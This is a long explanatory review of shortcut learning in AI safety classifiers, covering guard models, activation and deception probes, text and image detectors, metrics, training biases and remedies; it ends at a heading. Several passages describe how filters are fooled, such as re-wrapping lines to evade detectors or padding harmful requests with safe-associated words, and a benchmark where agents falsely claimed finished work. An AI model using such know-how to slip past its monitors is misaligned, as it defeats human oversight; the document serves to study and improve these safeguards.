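# Shortcut Features in AI Safety Filters and Monitors

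## Safety classifiers, shortcut features and how failure is measured

Safety classifiers are programs that sort text, images or the internal states of an AI model into categories such as harmful and harmless, or human-made and machine-made. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, re-wrapped the lines of machine-written scientific abstracts that a public detector had correctly flagged. They didn't change a word, but the detector then labelled a large share of the abstracts human-written.

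A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as where lines end when the label is who wrote the text. A classifier that relies on one fails when the cue no longer matches the label. The definition goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who illustrated it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved. A person would have gone by shape, but nothing in the training data singled out shape as the intended rule. Location fitted the pictures just as well, and so did a count of white pixels, since the moons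 were smaller.

### What the classifiers read, and where they sit

A guard model is a language model that developers train to label the prompts and responses passing between a user and a main model as harmful or harmless. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one, which labels the latest prompt or reply in a conversation as safe, controversial or unsafe and names the category of harm. It can block prompts before they reach the main model or replies before they reach the user, and one version scores a reply token by token while the main model is still writing. The team trained it on more than 1.19 million examples and tried to prevent shortcuts by pairing prompts such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the word "make" would not indicate harm, although "bomb" still appears in only one of the two prompts. A newer type of guard reasons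 from a written policy supplied at the time of use. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better.

An activation probe takes as its input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a prompt or writes a reply, rather than text. The probe's main advantage is that it adds almost no computation, since the model computes the activations anyway, whereas having a second language model check every message can double the cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini. A deception probe works the same way but uses different labels to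 separate a model's deceptive responses from its honest ones, so it monitors the model's conduct rather than the user's. The amount of computation matters for this kind of monitoring too. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys such systems, OpenAI monitors all tool-using traffic of its Astra model for misaligned behaviour and has noted that this takes significant computing power.

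Deployed systems often chain probes and classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an arrangement for its model Claude in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a stronger combination of probe and classifier for the final judgement. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because each leads only to a second check. But the second stage never receives an exchange that the first-stage probe let through, so a shortcut in that probe can cause misses that no later stage corrects. After a final alarm, the system may refuse the request or hand it to a weaker model, as happens with biology questions to Claude Fable 5 under the scheme in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

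AI-output detectors work outside the chat system and classify whether a text or image came from an AI system. Usually their only input is the finished text or image, without the prompt or the model's activations, and the model that might have produced it is often unknown. Publishers, reviewers and archives want them for scientific writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy sort text detectors into methods that compute statistics of style, methods that measure how probable a language model finds the text, and language models fine-tuned on labelled human and machine writing. An image detector uses the pixels, including any traces the file's history has left in them.

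### From activations to a score

Many of these probes are linear and simple to describe. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for every token at each layer. In the seven-billion-parameter model used in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), each list has 3,584 entries, and the paper's simplest probe has one weight per entry.

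To fit such a probe, developers collect examples with known labels, say 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and run each one through the language model, whose own weights stay fixed. They record the activations at one chosen layer. Wu and Wei keep the list for the last token of the prompt; a common alternative is to average over all tokens. Call the resulting list x. The probe consists of a list of weights w, of the same length, and a constant b, and it computes

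z = w·x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and the second line converts z into the score p, which lies between 0 and 1. For example, with two activations x = (2, 1), weights w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, z is 1.5 and p is about 0.82.

Training uses logistic regression, which adjusts w and b to make the total loss over all examples small, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing large. A harmful example with score p adds −log p to the loss, and a harmless one adds −log(1 − p). A harmful example therefore adds about 0.1 if its score is 0.9 and 2.3 if its score is 0.1. Because the loss depends only on labels and scores, training can lower it by using a pattern in the activations that tracks whether a request is harmful, or one that tracks the phrasing, topic or origin of the harmful training examples.

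### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

The system flags any message that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless examples that the classifier flags, and the true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful examples that it catches.

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms at scale. A rate of 1% on one million harmless messages gives 10,000 false alarms. If 1,000 harmful messages arrive alongside them and the classifier catches 900, only about one alarm in twelve is justified. Production targets are therefore far below 1%. Anthropic reports that its chained system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of deployment, or 500 per million.

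Researchers often prefer a measure that needs no threshold, such as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A deployed filter operates at one point on the curve, generally near the strict end, and a high AUROC is weak evidence of good performance there. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that work with software tools under pressure, a probe for false claims about completed work reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. There were only 37 deceptive runs,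 so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase from 7 catches to 21 as the false positive rate rose from 1% to 2% is hard to dismiss.

AUROC also does not detect a change in the input that raises every score by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but many more harmless messages now score above the old threshold.

The measured failure rate also depends on which examples are in the test. In-distribution testing uses data from the same sources as the training data, normally a random portion that the developers set aside. Out-of-distribution testing uses data from other sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes for malicious prompts on a pool of 18 datasets. Tested in-distribution, a probe had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin withheld each dataset from training in turn and tested on that one, the AUROC was 0.912. The chance that a harmless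 prompt scores higher than a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22.

The false positive rate also depends on which harmless examples are used to measure it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% on chemistry questions from the much harder GPQA. An in-distribution average can also hide how a classifier performs on uncommon cases. In one standard test, a classifier must identify whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and the training photographs include very few blond men. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that an ordinary classifier trained on these photographs was right 92.4% of the time overall and 50.5% of the time on the group it handled worst.

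### Three claims that need separate evidence

Saying that a safety classifier fails because of a shortcut involves three claims: that the dataset contains a cue that predicts the label, that the classifier uses this cue, and that the cue is absent or reversed in deployment. Writing on the subject often fails to distinguish these claims.

It is easy to show that a dataset contains a cue by using a surface baseline, a simple classifier that receives only superficial features. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used one to check a probe that flags harmful requests an AI agent is about to act on. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. A classifier that counted short strings of characters in the request reached 0.97 to 0.98, as expected, because the harmless requests in that comparison did not involve the harmful topic at all. Wu and Wei found the same problem in many public safety datasets,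 where the words alone predict the label. On some of these datasets, a probe comes close to its best performance after 32 training examples. They built their own datasets from pairs that differ in a few decisive words, such as a request about printing "twenty pound notes" and a matching one about "stage money notes".

A result like this shows that the benchmark is not evidence of anything deeper, but it does not show what the probe does, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. For example, some language models discard line breaks when they split text into tokens, so a detector built on one of them cannot use line breaks as a cue, however well they separate the data. Another detector, RADAR, does receive the line breaks, but its scores barely moved on average when Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed them in the same abstracts. Showing that a detector uses a cue requires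 a counterfactual edit like theirs, which changes the suspected cue and holds everything relevant to the label fixed. Voznyuk and Grabovoy compared this edit with a placebo edit, which reformats the text in the same manner without moving the cue towards the other class, to show how much of the effect is sensitivity to editing itself.

A classifier that demonstrably uses a cue may still work. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. Its predictions were reasonably good on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly poor on scans from new hospitals, where the shortcut no longer worked. Whether a shortcut does damage therefore depends on the traffic a classifier will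 meet, and no experiment on the classifier alone can settle it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy looked for a direct link between how easily surface features separate a dataset and how badly detectors trained on it transfer to other datasets. They found none, though with ten datasets they could have missed a moderate one.

A classifier can also misfire without relying on a shortcut. In June 2026, a journalist at Understanding AI asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter moved the conversation to a weaker model, as reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked as a safety margin. A classifier that had correctly learned this broad rule would have flagged the question, just as one reacting to a keyword would. Anthropic later cut such diversions by about 85% by rewriting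 the classifier's rules and retraining it. The high error rate on GPQA chemistry may instead reflect a lack of expertise, since larger classifiers generally made fewer of those errors.

### Harmless changes and deliberate attacks

The changes that matter for shortcut features are benign transformations, which leave the correct label unchanged and aren't designed to fool the classifier. For example, a user rewords a question, a mail program re-wraps a paragraph, or a website saves an image again at lower quality. In an attack, someone keeps searching until they find an input that gets past the filter. Geirhos and colleagues treat attacks as the worst case of out-of-distribution data, constructed against one particular model, and suggest that they can partly result from shortcut learning. An edit that is benign in one case can be an attack in another, as when a student reads how a detector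 works and then inserts the same line breaks that e-mailing an essay can add by accident.

Li and colleagues point to earlier findings that robustness against attacks does not carry over to ordinary shifts in the data. The reverse was also true of the Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues redesigned them to cope with very long prompts, an ordinary change in what users send, but report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. An attack success rate therefore cannot replace a test on inputs that have been reworded, re-wrapped or re-saved with no intent to deceive.

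## Why training favours easy cues

If two features both predict the training labels, which one a classifier uses depends on how training works. Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to use the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones. The two biases are different and apply to different kinds of safety classifier, though many papers use the terms interchangeably.

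### How fast a network learns a pattern

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing its weights a little in the direction that most reduces the loss. A change that corrects the output for one example also moves the outputs for other examples. The kernel approximation, which works best for very wide networks, treats these side effects as constant throughout training. A table K then holds all of them, and its entry for examples i and j gives how strongly a correction on j moves the output on i. With squared error as the loss and r as the list of errors on all examples, the errors change at the rate

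dr/dt = −K r

Some patterns of error shrink under this rule without changing shape. Mathematicians call them eigenvectors of K, or eigenfunctions when they consider all possible inputs. Each pattern k has its own rate λ_k, its eigenvalue, and after training time t the error along it is

error_k(t) = error_k(0) · exp(−λ_k t)

*Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks* (2024) gives this formula, where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

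Suppose two inputs are similar, such as two prompts that differ in one word, and a correction on either one moves its own output by 0.505 and the other's by 0.495. If both errors have the same sign, the corrections reinforce each other, and λ is 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If the errors have opposite signs, the corrections almost cancel, and λ is 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. At t = 5, only 0.7% of the shared error remains, but 95% of the opposite error does. If the correct outputs are 1 and 0 and the network starts at 0 for both, its outputs are now about 0.52 and 0.47. It has learned the average of the two labels and almost nothing about the difference between them. The opposite error doesn't fall to 0.7% until t = 500.

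The same thing happens with many inputs. A slowly varying function has similar values on neighbouring inputs, so their corrections add up, while the corrections for a rapidly varying function partly cancel. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves a version of this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where simpler polynomials have larger eigenvalues and networks learn them faster. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the gap in learning speed between simple and complicated functions grows polynomially with frequency for networks built from ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, and exponentially for networks with smooth units.

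In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues looked for this order in training runs. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles over the input range and the fastest with 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. When they randomly changed a trained network's weights, the fast waves deteriorated much more than the slow ones.

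They also trained a network to tell two classes of handwritten digits apart after adding a wave to the labels as noise. When the wave varied slowly, the network fitted the noise right away and performed worse on new images. When the wave varied quickly, the network learned the true labels first, and its error on new images reached a low point before the network began to fit the noise. Spectral bias therefore helps when the true labels vary slowly and the noise varies quickly. It can do harm when the correct label depends on a fine distinction, such as the one between printing banknotes and printing stage money, and a slowly varying cue predicts most of the labels.

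### Frequency of a function and frequency in an image

So far, frequency has meant how quickly a classifier's output changes as its input changes. Image researchers also use the word for how quickly brightness changes across a picture. A clear sky consists mostly of low image frequencies, while fur and film grain contain many high ones. A detector can rely on high image frequencies and still be a slowly varying function. For example, it might measure how strongly a fine checkerboard pattern is present in a picture and flag high values. The pattern has the highest image frequencies, but the detector's output changes smoothly with the pixel values. Spectral bias therefore gives no reason to expect a network to learn this function late. This matters because image generators can leave fine traces like the checkerboard.

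Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, distinguished the two meanings of frequency and measured the first in modern image classifiers. They added waves of different frequencies to the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks fitted slow waves almost immediately but never fitted the fastest ones in 250 passes through the data. The outputs of more accurate networks changed less between two pictures of the same class but more abruptly between pictures of different classes. The two kinds of frequency are related in practice, since the networks most readily learned functions of the low image frequencies that are common in natural photographs.

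The image frequencies a classifier learns first depend on the classes it has to separate. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, divided the image spectrum into four bands and built four synthetic datasets of four classes each. In each dataset, one class contained frequencies from only one band. This band was different each time, from the lowest in the first dataset to the highest in the fourth. The networks learned to recognise this class first in all four datasets, even when it contained only the highest frequencies. Another class contained all four bands. In two datasets, the network recognised this class about as well after the researchers removed two bands from the test images, which suggests that the network had been using only some of the available frequencies.

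Wang and colleagues call such a set of frequencies a frequency shortcut, and they found examples in photographs too. They identified the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for recognising Siamese cats, then removed the rest from pictures of other things. The network tended to classify the filtered pictures as Siamese cats. Pictures filtered this heavily are unlike anything in the training data, so the test is better evidence about what the classifier uses than about how often it would fail on ordinary photographs.

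*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks where fine texture should decide the answer, such as classifying tissue slides or fabrics and telling AI-generated images from photographs. Classifiers trained on these tasks relied mostly on a few low image frequencies, which the researchers attribute to shading, camera effects and other background features. Removing those frequencies from the training and test images raised in-distribution accuracy by up to 10%. This gain is unusual because a shortcut normally helps on data from the same sources as the training set. Şirin and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly, to include reliance on a weak cue that lowers accuracy even on such data.

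They also report gains of up to 40% on test images with artificial fog. That figure is harder to interpret because fog mostly alters low frequencies, so removing those frequencies after adding the fog also removed much of the fog. The gain was up to 8% on real photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds, where this problem does not arise. Together with the results on synthetic datasets, these results don't support a general rule that networks prefer low image frequencies. In the texture tasks, the low frequencies were few and strong, while the more informative high frequencies were spread over many small details.

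### Simplicity bias with two features

A logistic regression with two features is enough to show simplicity bias. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and the true feature always equals y. The easy cue equals 3y in 95% of the examples and −3y in the other 5%, the exceptions. The classifier predicts +1 when the weighted sum of the two features is positive.

Training starts with both weights at zero, so the classifier assigns probability 0.5 to the correct label of every example. The gradient for each weight is half the average product of the feature and the label. This is 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35 for the easy cue and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the true feature. One step of size 1 sets the weights to these values. A majority example with y = +1 then has a total of 3 × 1.35 + 0.5 = 4.55. An exception with y = +1 has a total of −4.05 + 0.5 = −3.55, so the classifier confidently gets it wrong.

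| Steps | Weight on easy cue | Weight on true feature | Probability of the correct label, majority | Probability of the correct label, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 23 | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

An example influences the next step in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives its correct label. After the first step, this influence drops from 0.5 to 0.01 for the majority, so these examples barely increase the weight of the true feature, even though it is right for all of them. The gradient for the true feature falls from 0.5 to 0.06 and now comes mostly from the exceptions. The classifier gets the exceptions wrong after the first step and needs 23 more to get them right.

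Li and colleagues measured this flattening in a classifier of toxic online comments. The gradient from the majority examples vanished quickly, while the gradient from the minority examples started high and faded later.

### Longer training and weight penalties

If training continues without a penalty on the weights, the weights in this example keep growing and their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. That classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a total of at least 1 in the correct direction. Here it gives the easy cue zero weight, so enough training would remove the shortcut.

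But real inputs have thousands of other features, which training can use to memorise the exceptions. Suppose there are 100 training examples, five of them exceptions, and each exception has an accidental feature of size 20 that no other example shares. The true feature alone meets the max-margin condition with a sum of squared weights of 1. A weight of 1/3 on the easy cue and 0.1 on each accidental feature meets it with a sum of only 0.16. The combination with the smallest sum puts 0.29 on the easy cue and 0.14 on the true feature. This classifier makes no errors on its training data but gets every new exception wrong.

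*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows this preference for shortcuts in a linear task where the true feature predicts the label perfectly. The classifier used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the rest. Optimisation had not got stuck, since the final training loss was about one billionth. A near-zero training loss therefore does not show that a classifier has found the intended feature.

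A penalty on large weights also favours the easy cue. To add 1 to the score, the easy cue needs a weight of 1/3 and the true feature needs a weight of 1, so the true feature's squared weight is nine times as large. When τ times the sum of squared weights is added to the average loss, the two-feature classifier gets the exceptions right at the end of training only if τ is below about 0.017. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives the general form. Along a direction in which the data has variance V, an effect of size v on the score adds a penalty of τv²/V, so for the same effect, features that vary less are penalised more.

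### What makes a feature strong

Researchers use feature strength as a name for how readily training picks up one feature rather than another. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, express the competition as a condition. If a fraction α of the examples follow the cue, the cue dominates early training when

(strength of the cue) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the true feature)

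If we use the sizes from the example as strengths, the left side is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and the right side is 1. Fazla and Hashemi prove that, for wide networks in the kernel approximation, this condition soon makes the expected loss lower than a coin flip's on the majority and higher on the exceptions. They leave open how to measure strength in a real dataset, so the condition is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

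Strength also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. Stochastic gradient descent relied on the shape of the digit for much longer than Muon, a newer optimizer that equalises the size of its updates across directions. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the ranking reversed, because gradient descent learned the pixel first. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that Muon learns features in parallel when each update uses the whole dataset, but one after another, from strong to weak, when each update uses a small batch.

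The amount of training data can determine whether a model learns an easy cue or the true rule. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule plus corrections for its errors. A cue that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per label. If the true rule makes no errors but takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the cue gives the shorter total up to about 3,500 examples, and the true rule does beyond that.

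More data is not always safer. Marty and colleagues built a task with digit shapes, colours that often matched the label, and small watermarks that identified each image's source. Their theory predicts that a learner moves from colour to shape as data increases, and that with still more data it can start to memorise the watermarks, which fail on new sources. Their networks shifted between features as predicted. This suggests that adding examples from the same few sources may eventually teach a safety classifier to recognise the sources.

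A classifier may learn a feature without using it in its predictions. In a well-known experiment from 2020, Shah and colleagues joined an easy image of a digit to a harder photograph of a car or truck. Each half predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and altering the photograph made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the strongest components of networks trained on the same task and reports that they generally learn from the photograph too. If so, part of the problem lies in how the network weighs its features at the output, which is much easier to change than the features themselves.

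### Linear probes on frozen activations

The two-feature example is a small linear probe, so most of the account of simplicity bias applies directly to activation probes. In a probe, a feature's size is how much the activations vary along its direction. A topic or writing style that shifts the activations strongly therefore has an advantage over a weak trace of dishonesty, even if the trace is more reliable. Probes can also memorise their training data. A probe with 3,584 weights can usually separate 1,000 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels, because it has more weights than examples.

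Spectral bias does not apply to linear probes in the same way, because a linear probe's score cannot oscillate as the activations change, so the probe has no rapidly varying functions to learn late. Spectral bias may have influenced which features the language model computes, but only before probe training began. The linear counterpart is that a probe trained with squared error learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most.

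The findings about optimizers apply even less to a logistic regression probe with a weight penalty. Such a probe has exactly one best solution, and any optimizer that runs to convergence will reach it. The data, the penalty and the scaling of the activations determine that solution, and the order of learning matters only if training stops early.

Training also approaches the max-margin classifier only in the limit, and may never get near it. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers without a penalty on the features of image and text networks. After ten times the usual number of steps, the weights had not converged to the max-margin direction. The smallest margin was also a poor guide to accuracy on the different groups of examples.

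One remedy is to remove differences in scale before fitting the probe. In the two-feature example, shrinking the easy cue to size 1 lowers its first gradient from 1.35 to 0.45, just below the true feature's, and the classifier labels the exceptions correctly after one step. For activations, rescaling each entry separately is not enough, because a feature is usually spread over many correlated entries. Whitening rescales and recombines the entries so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated.

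Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points, while rescaling each entry separately did worse than no treatment. On MultiNLI, a text task where words such as "not" are the misleading cue, whitening made no significant difference. Whitening can be used without knowing the shortcut, but it relies on the shortcut varying more than the true feature, which may not be the case for negation words. MultiNLI was the only text dataset in the comparison, so the large gain on bird pictures is weak evidence that whitening helps probes on language models.

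### General remedies and their assumptions

Group reweighting is the most direct remedy if developers know the cue and have labelled the training examples for it. It gives more weight to examples with rare combinations of label and cue. In the two-feature example, counting each exception 19 times makes the cue right exactly half the time. The gradient for the cue's weight is then zero, and training increases only the weight on the true feature.

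Several methods try to find the exceptions without such labels by looking for examples with a high loss early in training. Fazla and Hashemi's theorem gives a reason to expect this to work, but mislabelled or simply difficult examples also have high losses. Fazla and Hashemi therefore train one model to learn the easy cue and a second to learn what the first misses, and score every example on both. Using these scores to select a tenth of Waterbirds for training improved an ordinary classifier's worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

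Retraining only the last layer takes less compute. Developers keep the rest of the trained network and replace its final linear layer with a new one, fitted on held-out data in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. Earlier work had found gains even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that the method didn't need better-balanced data. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of both datasets and found that retraining helped when the held-out data was better balanced than the training data, and generally not otherwise. On Waterbirds, for instance, the usual procedure takes its held-out examples from a validation set that is better balanced than the training set.

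This is directly relevant to activation probes, because fitting a probe to a frozen network is the same operation as retraining its last layer. Fitting a new linear layer does not by itself protect against shortcuts, and the result depends largely on what is in the probe's training data. Making the groups in that data equal in size isn't always best, as worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell when the groups approached equal size. Each of these benchmarks also has a single known cue, whereas prompt datasets from many sources contain many cues at once. General remedies of this kind have failed on malicious-prompt classifiers.

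Generative classifiers change the training objective instead of the data. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the whole input given each label, then chooses the label that makes the input most probable. After learning the easy cue, it must still model the rest of the input, so the loss on the majority does not flatten. Li and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary training and two remedies, one that gives extra weight to examples with a high loss early in training (Just Train Twice) and one that balances the classes. They trained every model from scratch and chose settings without information about the shortcut. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

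| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Hair colour, worst group | Toxic comments, worst group | Toxic comments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2 | 50.5 | 53.3 | 90.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Class balancing | 31.6 | 68.9 | 58.1 | 90.1 |
| Generative classifier | 79.4 | 69.4 | 61.4 | 79.8 |

The improvement on Waterbirds is very large, but on hair colour the generative classifier barely beats class balancing. On toxic comments, the closest of these tasks to a safety filter, worst-group accuracy was about 8 points higher than with ordinary training, but average accuracy was almost 11 points lower. The gain appears to come from the objective. When Li and colleagues trained a model of the same design to predict both the text and the label, but not the text given the label, its worst-group accuracy stayed at 35%, compared with 61% for the generative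 version.

In a simplified setting with artificial data, Li and colleagues also found that the generative classifier can lose its advantage. It favours features that take consistent values within each class, and when the researchers made the true feature four times as variable, it did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Harmful requests and deceptive replies take many forms, so a safety classifier could well face the same problem. Generative classifiers also need more computation, since a text version must process each message once for every possible label. Li and colleagues describe the computation currently needed to run them, especially for images, as impractically high.

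## Guard models that react to keywords and refusal phrases

Before guard models, online platforms used toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues reported that these classifiers flagged comments merely for mentioning groups that are often targets of abuse. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that surface features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate-speech labels than those of white-aligned English. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) trace the problem with group names to the training data, where hateful comments target these groups so often that their names help predict the label. In one dataset they describe, a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising that author's style.

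Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many comments that argued against hate speech and missed too much hate speech that avoided slurs and group names. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score a chat model's replies during training, were 4% less accurate on average for African American Language than for mainstream English. Chat models can also react to identity terms. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."

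*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether current guard models can distinguish a slur used as an insult from the same word used with pride by the group it targets. The test used 300 social-media posts annotated by members of these groups. WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. A classifier that reacted to the word alone would do the same, but the test included no versions of the posts without the slur, so it can't confirm this explanation. The posts also differ from the chatbot conversations WildGuard was designed for.

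Google's guard model ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input, so Chance and Chang added a statement to it that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The guard became more lenient without getting better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses.

### How keywords predict the label

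Language models wrote many of the examples in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, and such examples tend to follow a pattern. The safe prompts are typically questions, and the harmful ones tend to be instructions to write or create something. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how strongly each word w is associated with a label y by its local mutual information:

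LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The measure multiplies how often a word and a label occur together by a logarithm, which compares how common the label is when the word is present with how common it is overall. If half the data is safe, a word that makes up 2% of the data and appears with the safe label 90% of the time scores 0.018 × log 1.8, or about 0.011. A word that makes up 0.01% of the data and always appears with the safe label scores only about 0.00007. The measure therefore tends to give higher scores to common words, which matter most to the training loss. The question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can" had the strongest links to the safe label.

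Tasawong and colleagues then used the 100 words most associated with each label in two tests. They first built prompts from 1 to 100 randomly chosen harmful-associated words, which a guard should pass because the words form no request. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally rejected more of these prompts as the number of words grew, but this did not happen with prompts made of random words. A long list of harmful-associated words is an odd input, though. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that adding many words linked to one label may change what a prompt means or add real evidence for that label.

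The other test added words associated with safe requests to 683 harmful requests, which remained harmful. With many words added, WildGuard wrongly accepted 20 requests and NemoGuard 135. Their recall on this benchmark suggests they would have accepted about 5 and 40 without the added words. The words therefore increased errors for both guards, but much more for NemoGuard.

Natural prompts can cause similar errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how often guard models flagged harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three (12 of about 113). Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, or only 4 prompts. ShieldGemma flagged none. Activation probes can also react to trigger words.

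### Six datasets with different keywords

Tasawong and colleagues examined whether keywords affect performance on ordinary benchmarks by comparing the distribution of keywords in six test sets with WildGuard's accuracy on those sets. The table shows the percentage of words in safe prompts that came from each keyword list. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Dataset | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Harmful-associated words in safe prompts | WildGuard precision | WildGuard recall |
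|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0 | 16.5 | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4 | 13.2 | 98.4 | 91.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5 | 27.6 | 92.6 | 85.1 |
| OR-Bench | 14.6 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 99.2 |
| ToxicChat | 10.7 | 23.8 | 57.4 | 91.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3 | 26.3 | 58.2 | 95.8 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7 | 31.2 | 68.8 | 99.0 |

In WildGuard's training data, safe prompts contain twice as many safe-associated words as harmful-associated words. XSTest has a similar balance, and almost all of WildGuard's alarms on it were correct. The balance is reversed in the other five datasets, and on four of them 31% to 60% of its alarms were false. The fifth, WildGuardTest, is the exception, and it comes from the same source as the training data.

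This pattern fits a keyword shortcut, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Precision depends on how many of the prompts are harmful, and the safe prompts from OR-Bench come from its hard subset. All six guards in the study had low precision on OR-Bench, at most 72.5%. XSTest is also evidence against a pure keyword explanation. Its harmful prompts contain 36.2% safe-associated words and only 13.5% harmful-associated ones, so a program that only counted keywords would let most of them through. WildGuard caught 91.5% of them, so it evidently uses other information too. The benchmark results alone can't show how much of its error comes from keywords.

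### Subtracting the keyword effect

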